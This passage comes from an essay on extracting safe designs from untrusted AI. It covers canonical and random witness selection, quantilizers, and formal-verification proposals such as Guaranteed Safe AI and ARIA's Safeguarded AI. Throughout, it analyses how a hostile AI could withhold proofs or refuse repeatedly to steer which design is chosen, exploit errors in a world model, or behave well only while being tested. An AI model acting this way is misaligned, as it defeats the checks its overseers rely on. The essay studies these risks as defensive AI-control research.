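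Even here, if the client submits ten compilers and uses the first to get a proof, the AI can choose among them by withholding proofs for the others. Someone also still has to design a good compiler and state the right guarantee, so Bob's point about where the hard work lies applies to engineering too, though less strongly, because engineers often know what they want to prove.

### Theorem provers as components and as warning signs

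Before language models could do serious mathematics, Sarma and Hay argued in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) that mathematical software was a good place to start with oracles. They were interested in "domain-specific oracles", parts of a larger AI system that answer questions on one subject. They thought consumer question-answering systems varied too much in how they worked to be worth analyzing this way. Computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, seemed to them more stable and easier to study.

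Computer algebra systems made mistakes that theorem provers avoided. For example, one returns xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1) as the integral of xⁿ, which divides by zero when n = −1. The correct integral in that case is the logarithm of x. Theorem provers were poor at algebra, however, so Sarma and Hay wanted to combine the two. In one example from earlier work, the proof assistant Isabelle set up an induction to show that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 5, and the algebra system Maple expanded (n+1)⁵ for it. Neither could do the whole proof alone. The safest combination would also prove every step of the algebra.

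Sarma and Hay thought that flaws in a mathematical oracle carry little inherent risk as long as people use it only for mathematics, but that a more general AI might exploit the same flaws to deceive its user. They also suggested using such oracles to prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly. The Riemann proof shows that even an enormous proof can now be checked extremely reliably. Reliable checking addresses wrong answers, which were most of what Sarma and Hay set out to fix, but it doesn't determine which of many right answers a prover will give.

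The proof also revived an older worry that the search itself could do the damage. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, possibly devised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom's book includes a version too. The AI might then return a valid proof. Limiting the answer to one bit restricts the information it can carry, but gives no protection if the AI can act in other ways while it works, so Alice has to assume that the chamber prevents this.

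Yudkowsky reacted to the real proof with alarm. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reprints his statement that the hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most clearly named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. His concern would remain even if Alpöge had published only the answer "yes", because it is about what else the same methods can produce. Williams considers such generalization possible but thinks the abilities behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

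In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) accepts that AI research will probably speed up but disagrees that the proof makes a catastrophe more likely. Snider thinks it lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before AI could act broadly in the world on its own. Snider also trusts Claude enough to leave it running unsupervised on a computer for weeks, and points out that there were no reports of it trying to steal a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Snider hopes a similar system could work through the billions of features inside a neural network and help make AI safe.

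This hope rests on Claude's good behavior, since Alpöge did not confine it to one-bit answers. That behavior is evidence, but mostly about a task where a checker would have caught a false result. In safety research the AI would have to suggest what to look for and what to prove, which brings back Bob's objection. A commenter on Snider's post raises the separate possibility that lasting control of a superintelligent AI is impossible. If so, even an honest AI researcher could only report that it had found no method, and the commenter expects people would tell it to try harder.

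## Ways to take the choice of witness away from the prover

An untrustworthy AI is less dangerous as a designer if it has no say in which acceptable design the client gets. The client could set a rule that singles out one witness, such as the smallest, and accept only that one, or it could draw a witness at random. Computer scientists have studied both methods, mostly for other purposes.

### Insisting on the smallest witness

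Firoiu's remedy for slow proofs in Lean was to build the number one binary digit at a time. At each step the client asks for a proof that some suitable number continues with 0 and a proof that some suitable number continues with 1, then writes down whichever digit gets a proof. A number with K digits takes at most 2K requests. If K is unknown, the client can find the smallest K that works with a similar series of requests.

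Firoiu had in mind problems with a single answer. If φ has many witnesses, the prover can steer the client by withholding proofs, as the AI in Alice's box could. The client can prevent this by writing a 1 only after receiving a proof that no witness continues the bits written so far with a 0. The result is then always the smallest witness, and the prover can only stop the process.

Proving that no witness exists can take a huge amount of computation. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) shows that the numbers from 1 to n can be colored with five colors so that a, b and a + b never all have the same color when n is 160, but not when n is 161. A computer finds a coloring for 160 in under a minute, and anyone can check it by going through 6,400 sums. Proving that there is none for 161 took over 14 years of processor time and produced a proof of two petabytes (two million gigabytes), which took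 another 36 years of processor time to check.

A proof that nothing exists has to rule out every candidate, whereas one example is enough to prove that something does. For a design 1,000 bits long, there may be nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ smaller candidates to exclude, although a good argument can exclude many at once. How hard this is depends on the specification. *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae* (Reith and Vollmer, 1998) studies the problem of finding the first solution, in dictionary order, of various restricted kinds of logical formula. For each kind, the problem is either fairly easy or as hard as any in the class OptP, which includes finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

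Some of the prover's freedom is easy to remove. Heule counted 2,447,113,088 valid colorings of the numbers 1 to 160, treating colorings as the same if they differ only in which color is called which. That gives a prover about 31 bits of choice. Naming the colors would add almost 7 more, since five names can be assigned in 120 ways. Heule removed those 7 bits to reduce the computation, by adding a few conditions, such as that 1 gets the first color and 2 gets the second. A client who understands a symmetry in the specification can do the same, but the other 31 bits are much harder to remove.

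### The same answer from every run

The rule can pick any witness, not just the smallest, as long as it picks only one and the client can enforce the choice. In *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, Gat and Goldwasser (2011) looked for programs that use random numbers but almost always return the same answer.

If only remainders after division by 17 count, half of the numbers from 1 to 16 are squares. For example, 2 is a square because 6² = 36 leaves remainder 2. A program can find a non-square by testing random numbers. This is fast even when 17 is replaced by an enormous prime, but each run may return a different number. A program can instead start from −1, which here is the same as 16, and keep taking the smaller of the two square roots until it reaches a number that has none. For 17, it goes from 16 to 4 to 2 to 6. The fast methods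 for finding square roots also use random numbers, but the final answer is always 6, even though the smallest non-square is 3. Lenstra had solved this problem for squares, and Gat and Goldwasser extended the solution to higher powers.

Computer scientists now call such algorithms pseudodeterministic. Gat and Goldwasser suggested using them to generate public cryptographic constants. People who distrust each other can each run the program and would notice if anyone substituted a different constant. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025) lists several problems studied this way, including the construction of primes, and calls it an important open question which problems have efficient pseudodeterministic algorithms. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) extends the search to quantum computers, where measurement itself produces a random answer.

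A client who can't run the search has to rely on a prover, and needs a proof that the answer is the canonical witness, the one the rule picks. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) defines such a proof as a conversation between a powerful prover and a verifier with limited time. If the prover is honest, the verifier outputs the canonical witness with probability at least 2/3. Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier outputs either the canonical witness or a rejection, again with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the conversation brings both probabilities close to 1.

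One of their examples is matching two networks that have the same structure. Take a square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, and another with corners A, B, C and D. They can be matched in eight ways, and the rule might be to pick the first in alphabetical order, ABCD, which matches 1 to A, 2 to B and so on. The prover supplies one matching and a list of the first square's symmetries, from which the verifier can generate all the other matchings and pick the first. But a dishonest prover could supply ADCB and leave the reflections off the list. The verifier would then find only ADCB, BADC, CBAD and DCBA, and output ADCB.

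The verifier therefore needs a proof that the list is complete, which means proving that certain pairs of networks do not match. For each pair, the verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, relabels it at random and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they match, the relabeled copy could have come from either one, so a prover that falsely claims they differ can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

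This shortcut depends on the structure of the problem and probably has no general version. NP-complete problems, such as satisfying an arbitrary logical formula, are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if any NP-complete problem had a pseudodeterministic proof with a fixed number of rounds, a long series of complexity classes that theorists believe to be different would be equal. The theorem concerns methods that work for every instance, so a particular specification may still have a canonical witness that is easy to certify. If the number of rounds may grow with the size of the problem, a prover can always certify the smallest witness, but it may need an enormous amount of computation. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives proofs for some easier problems in which the prover's work is close to that of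 the best known ordinary algorithm.

### Drawing a witness at random

Suppose 2⁴⁰ designs, about a trillion, meet a specification, and 2¹⁰ of them, or 1,024, are harmful. A hostile prover that can find a harmful design will deliver one. If the client instead picks one of the 2⁴⁰ designs uniformly at random, the chance that it is harmful is 2¹⁰/2⁴⁰ = 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

When witnesses are common, the client can simply try random candidates until one passes, which takes about five tries for a multiple of 5. But if these designs are 256 bits long, only one candidate in 2²¹⁶ passes. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, give a method that works even then. It needs a source of correct answers to yes-or-no questions about whether a solution of a given kind exists. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani had previously shown how to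 make a nearly uniform draw with such a source, or an exactly uniform one with a more powerful source. For designs of n bits, the method runs as follows:

1. If there are at most 2n² witnesses, list them all and pick one at random.
2. Otherwise, choose a random hash function that sorts the witnesses into cells, with fewer than 2n² in each.
3. Pick a cell at random and list the witnesses in it.
4. Pick a random number j from 1 to 2n². If the list has a jth witness, output it. If not, report failure and start again.

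Without the last step, witnesses in nearly empty cells would be chosen more often. In the example, n² is 2¹⁶, so the hash function would typically make 2²⁴ cells with about 2¹⁶ witnesses each. Each witness is chosen with probability 2⁻²⁴ × 2⁻¹⁷ = 2⁻⁴¹, however full its cell is. The probabilities of the 2⁴⁰ witnesses add up to one half, so about half the runs succeed, and a successful run is equally likely to produce any of the witnesses. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* adapts the method for practical use on logical formulas. The adapted method draws witnesses faster and more evenly than the best rival that can handle problems of similar size.

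The method assumes that the answers are correct. If the prover supplies them, it can support a "yes" with an example, but a "no" again requires a proof that no example exists. Without that proof, the prover could deny that a cell contains any witness other than the one it prefers.

The result also depends on how the client encodes designs. Suppose each harmful design has 30 extra bits that do nothing, while the other designs have none. There are then 2³⁰ ways to write each harmful design, or 2⁴⁰ strings for all the harmful designs, and a uniform draw over strings returns a harmful design about half the time. The client therefore has to decide which distribution to draw from.

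### Drawing from what people would do

MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantilizer," which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. It starts with a base distribution, such as all the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1).

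No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, and c(a) is some cost that is never negative, then

expected cost ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under D).

If the engineers' own designs cause $1,000 of damage on average, designs from a 0.1-quantilizer cause at most $10,000 on average, and designs from a 0.01-quantilizer at most $100,000. The client doesn't have to know what kind of damage to expect, because the bound holds for every kind.

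The same reasoning applies to picking at random from the engineers' designs that meet a specification, with q as the fraction that meet it. If one in 100 meets it and one in a billion of all their designs is harmful, then at most one in ten million of the accepted designs is harmful. If the specification is so strict that only one design in a million meets it, the bound rises to one in a thousand. The guarantee is therefore weakest for designs that people could hardly produce themselves, which are the ones for which a client most needs a very capable AI.

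Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on which way the stated goal errs. Quantilizers have the best guarantee if the goal can greatly overrate actions but not greatly underrate them. If there is no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of people has a guarantee. The quality of the human examples also matters. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that teachers may forget to mention some mistakes but shouldn't often make them themselves.

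Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games with misleading goals. In one, the program was meant to drive a car to a finishing line, but the goal rewarded it for staying far to the right, and a program that maximized the goal parked on a hill. In another, it was meant to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the goal rewarded leaning, and the maximizer fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated the best-scoring human games, did better than the maximizers in all three. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also did substantially better than a program that imitated all the human games, but only in the hopping game. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than that program. One of those two was pinball, the only game in which the theory gives a guarantee. Carey ran each program only five times.

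MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Ten decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to such sequences and gives an efficient algorithm for finite Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of them.

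A later result supports limiting optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximizing a stated goal unless the goal contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that even a little of this information is enough for some goal to improve on present performance, if the agent stays close enough to a base distribution. The theorem doesn't give a client a way to find that goal or to determine how close the agent must stay.

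### Common defects and repeated refusals

Random selection helps only against rare defects. If half of the 2⁴⁰ designs share a defect, a design drawn uniformly at random has it with probability one half, and a client who draws ten designs will almost certainly get at least one with the defect. Rates this high are realistic, given how many working AI-written web applications were successfully attacked with known exploits.

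Many common defects are missing safeguards that nobody asked for. Suppose a safeguard works only if 20 particular bits have the right values, and the specification leaves those bits free. Then only about one in a million acceptable designs has the safeguard. A uniform draw from these designs would nearly always miss it, but a competent engineer might include it out of habit. This is a good reason to prefer a human base distribution to a uniform one.

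In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, a post about getting safe answers from an untrustworthy AI, the writer Gwern objects that insecurity is the default, so even an innocent plan to cure cancer might leave a database with its standard password. The post's author replies that removing deliberate selection is still a large gain, because the client then has to guard only against accidents and human attackers. The 2⁴⁰ example supports both of them, because a random draw nearly eliminates the danger from the 1,024 harmful designs but does not reduce the chance of getting a defect that half the designs share.

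A canonical witness can also be bad by accident, and some rules make this more likely. If the client asks for the shortest program, it will lack any safeguards the specification doesn't require, because they would make it longer. It may also be very slow, since a brute-force search is often short. But everyone who uses the same rule gets the same program, so they can share the work of examining it and fix the specification if they find a problem. Whoever chooses the rule can also influence the result, as with publicly derived constants.

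Both methods allow the prover to refuse, but refusals are more dangerous with random draws. If the client makes a new draw whenever the prover fails to deliver, up to ten draws in all, a hostile prover can refuse until it likes the result. This raises the probability of drawing one of the 1,024 harmful designs only to about one in 100 million, but it raises the probability of a defect that half the designs share from 50% to 99.9%. The client can avoid this by fixing the random numbers in advance and giving the same numbers to a second prover if the first refuses. With a canonical witness, refusing doesn't change the result, because any prover that answers has to give the same one.

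## Proposals to accept AI designs on the strength of a safety proof

Canonical witnesses and random draws limit the prover's choice of design. Some AI safety researchers would instead let an untrusted AI choose any design but accept it only with a proof that the design is safe. The AI could then submit any design that meets the specification, so the specification has to rule out every unacceptable one.

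In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying this rule to drones, DNA synthesizers and the chips that run AI. Their scheme extends proof-carrying code from programs to physical machines. For example, a drone's control system would not let it take off without a proof that the flight is safe. They consider this the only way to guarantee control of an AI more capable than people.

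### Why a hostile AI's proof is still a proof

Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a system that can express ordinary mathematics. People can understand a program that short, and they need to understand only the checker and the specification, not the AI or its proof. A machine can validate proofs, they write, "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them", that is, whether or not the AI shares its users' goals. A hostile AI can withhold a proof, like the AI in Alice's box, but it can't fake one.

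*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot guarantee that an AI system is safe. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI that can recognize a test may also behave well until the test is over.

The framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification in that model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on how anyone built the AI. Regulators and the public can also read and dispute a written specification. Rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as nuclear treaties rely on verification.

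Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about large neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy. They propose using AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and prove the code correct. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, software extracted a trained network's method for adding numbers and wrote it in Python, and the verifier Dafny helped prove that the method works for any numbers. Tegmark would make it illegal to build highly general AI without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell medicines without them.

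The 2023 paper also argues that a system without a safety proof must have a flaw. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Since a computer has only finitely many states, the argument goes, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a hostile AI may find out how. But a safe machine may have no proof short enough for anyone to find, for instance if the only proof checks each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states of a 1,000-bit memory.

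### A DNA synthesizer that refuses dangerous orders

Both papers discuss DNA synthesizers, machines that build DNA to match a given sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use an AI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make it. Their proposal would require proofs at every stage, including from the synthesizer. Dalrymple and colleagues include a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets.

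Suppose that an untrusted AI designs such a machine, and that the client has a list H of sequences from known pathogens. The specification could be:

for every order s, the DNA that the machine makes contains no run of 50 letters that occurs in H.

The AI returns a design and a proof. One part of the proof concerns the control software, which compares every run of 50 letters with H before it opens a valve. The other part relies on the world model, in which the first valve adds an A, the second a C, and so on. Together, the two parts imply that no forbidden run leaves the machine.

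Suppose a user swaps the bottles of A and C, and orders a pathogen's sequence with those two letters also swapped. The software almost certainly finds no match, and the machine makes the pathogen. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a machine with its bottles in the right places. The client could require a sensor that identifies the contents of each bottle, but the world model would then have to describe the sensor too.

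Even with the right bottles, the specification leaves a great deal to the AI. A machine could meet it and still refuse every order, change a letter in every order from a particular hospital, or send copies of a drug company's secret designs to a competitor. The client can prevent the changed letters by requiring the machine to make exactly what the customer ordered or nothing, but the machine could still send the copies.

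Tegmark and Omohundro's own examples have similar gaps. They write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code that protected American nuclear missiles against unauthorized launch was 00000000. A lock with that code could meet the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which captures everything people might want in every context. A hand-written rule about H is at level 3. Only a level 7 specification would rule out every side property the client might regret. They also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, such as a limit of one accident per million trips rather than "as few accidents as possible", so that there is no pressure to keep optimizing afterward. But a hostile AI can still choose among the designs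 that stay within the limit.

### Forbidden effects and permitted effects

The rule about H forbids certain products. A client could instead forbid certain consequences, or let the machine make only the products on a list.

| Rule for the synthesizer | What the world model must describe | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Make nothing that matches H | The machine | New pathogens, and short fragments that a buyer can join |
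| Make nothing that will harm people | The machine, the human body and what buyers do with DNA | Harm that the model fails to predict |
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The machine | Harmful uses of approved sequences |

The second rule resembles Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious biological example, a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a cautious limit. The agent could detect a virus that nobody has seen before, but its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease.

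Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticizes both papers. In a LessWrong comment on the essay, a reader gives an example from software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in a MySQL server elsewhere on the internet, perhaps through a series of normal requests, because the world model would have to include the code of that server and of everything else the program might reach.

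A list of permitted effects avoids this, because the proof only has to show that the device stays within the list. But the world model must then cover every way the device can affect its surroundings. For a computer, that includes the timing of its answers and the radio waves from its circuits, as Bob pointed out to Alice. People also have to decide in advance which effects are harmless, alone and in combination. An approved list of DNA sequences, for example, would block a new medicine until someone added it.

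People are difficult to include in a world model under any of these rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the design to be safe for all of them, so that nobody has to predict which one the person will choose. But the set needs limits, because no moving car can be proved safe if a pedestrian may step directly in front of it at any moment. If the set excludes that action, the guarantee fails when someone takes it.

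### Dickson's objections

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification covered bugs in the code, but not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

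Biological systems are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate it in a complete human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from detailed measurements of the body, but a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection, noting that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

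Some harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, so a rule against false statements would not prevent all misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and add that an easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm once an AI optimizes for it.

Even a perfect proof about a design doesn't show that the client's machine was built to that design. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. Running a rarely used instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical machines would require intensive, continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

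In the LessWrong discussion, Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has its own reliable models. Another participant objects that someone who knew only the fundamental laws could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers rely on measurements and generous safety margins. Dickson's point about biology holds even if Omohundro is right about the laws, because knowing the equations doesn't make it possible to solve them for 36 trillion cells.

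A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, thinks Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the papers make, since a synthesizer can refuse known pathogens without simulating human bodies. This is true of the rule about H, but Dickson's objections do apply to other proposals in the papers. The paper that contains that rule also includes the bioengineering agent, and Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to produce only molecules that are "provably safe for humans".

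### Narrower targets, probabilities and help from AI

The most convincing reply is to begin with narrow problems. Besides synthesizers and login systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that work only in certain places, stop after a fixed time, or have a remote off switch. Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems so that their safety is easy to prove. Designing this way also helps against results such as Young's, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Such results concern the hardest cases, which a designer can often avoid.

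Securing particular machines doesn't control an AI that uses other machines. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagines a hostile AI that builds its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem and thinks the risk is greatest in the years before all AI runs on proven hardware.

Another reply is to settle for probabilities. Suppose that a design is provably safe for n steps in the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the design is safe in reality with probability at least

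(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. They therefore also suggest approving a system for a limited time, monitoring whether events still fit the model, and switching to a simple backup if they don't.

The formula requires ε to hold for the design that the AI chose. A model that is wrong in only one situation in a million offers little protection if a hostile AI can find that situation and design a machine that steers toward it. The AI might not need to be hostile to exploit the model's errors. Thompson's search for a tone detector, for example, used physical effects that a digital model of the chip would have left out.

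A limit on average harm can also permit targeted harm. A self-driving car could cause at most one death per million trips and still be certain to kill one particular passenger, if that person's trips are rare enough. To prevent this, the client would have to apply the limit to each passenger separately.

In response to doubts about world models, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them openly. This is an advantage because people can then challenge them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people may not be able to inspect the AI's own model, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may be no model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable.

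Researchers are trying to get AI to learn world models that people can analyze. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic model as they learn, and cites earlier work that measured how far such models depart from the original. Accurate prediction would not be enough, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works.

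AI can help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it propose and criticize them, and find cases on which two versions disagree. For the synthesizer, an AI critic might point out that a machine that refuses every order meets the rule, which the client could easily confirm. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before it surpassed human experts. AI systems have since found many faults in formal specifications of short programs, so Dickson's doubt looks too pessimistic for software, though not necessarily for biology. As with programs, the critic should not be the AI that produces the design.

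### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a program that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes the original plan, which was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

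Part of the money pays for theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams developing languages for world models, specifications and proofs, including one working on supermartingale certificates. Such a certificate is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to each state of a system, and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If V starts at 1 and is at least a million in every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most one in a million. An AI can find V by any method, because the checker only has to confirm these properties.

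Ammann says that a specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. That can be a weak standard. If a power grid would certainly black out without a controller, even a poor controller does better than nothing.

In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* announced that nine teams would work toward applications. One team, studying pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses, according to ARIA's program page, *Safeguarded AI*. This is useful groundwork, but not yet an AI system working under a proved guarantee.

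The program changed direction in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team developing specialized AI because general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. It moved the £18 million set aside for the team to the tools for modeling and proof. It later canceled a second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and now considers this disproved. A gatekeeper doesn't protect people from an AI that someone else runs without one. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

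ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modeling the world. Still, the new focus is closer to what Dickson recommended, since a program is much easier to describe exactly than a human body.

In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* invited teams to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its security. Such proofs used to take too much work; the one for the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA hopes AI can do most of the searching, and stresses that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

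Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* cites as a sign of progress a team that used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, so on its own it doesn't guarantee any compression.

ARIA's plan takes such gaps into account. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent "red team" attacks it for a week, and the last week is for review. ARIA says the attacks are necessary because a specification may be incomplete and real attackers may use routes that nobody considered. The proofs also don't cover deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers or leaks through physical effects. ARIA cites estimates that the kinds of attack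 it aims to prevent account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA planned for the first projects to start in September 2026, and the program is due to end in late 2027.
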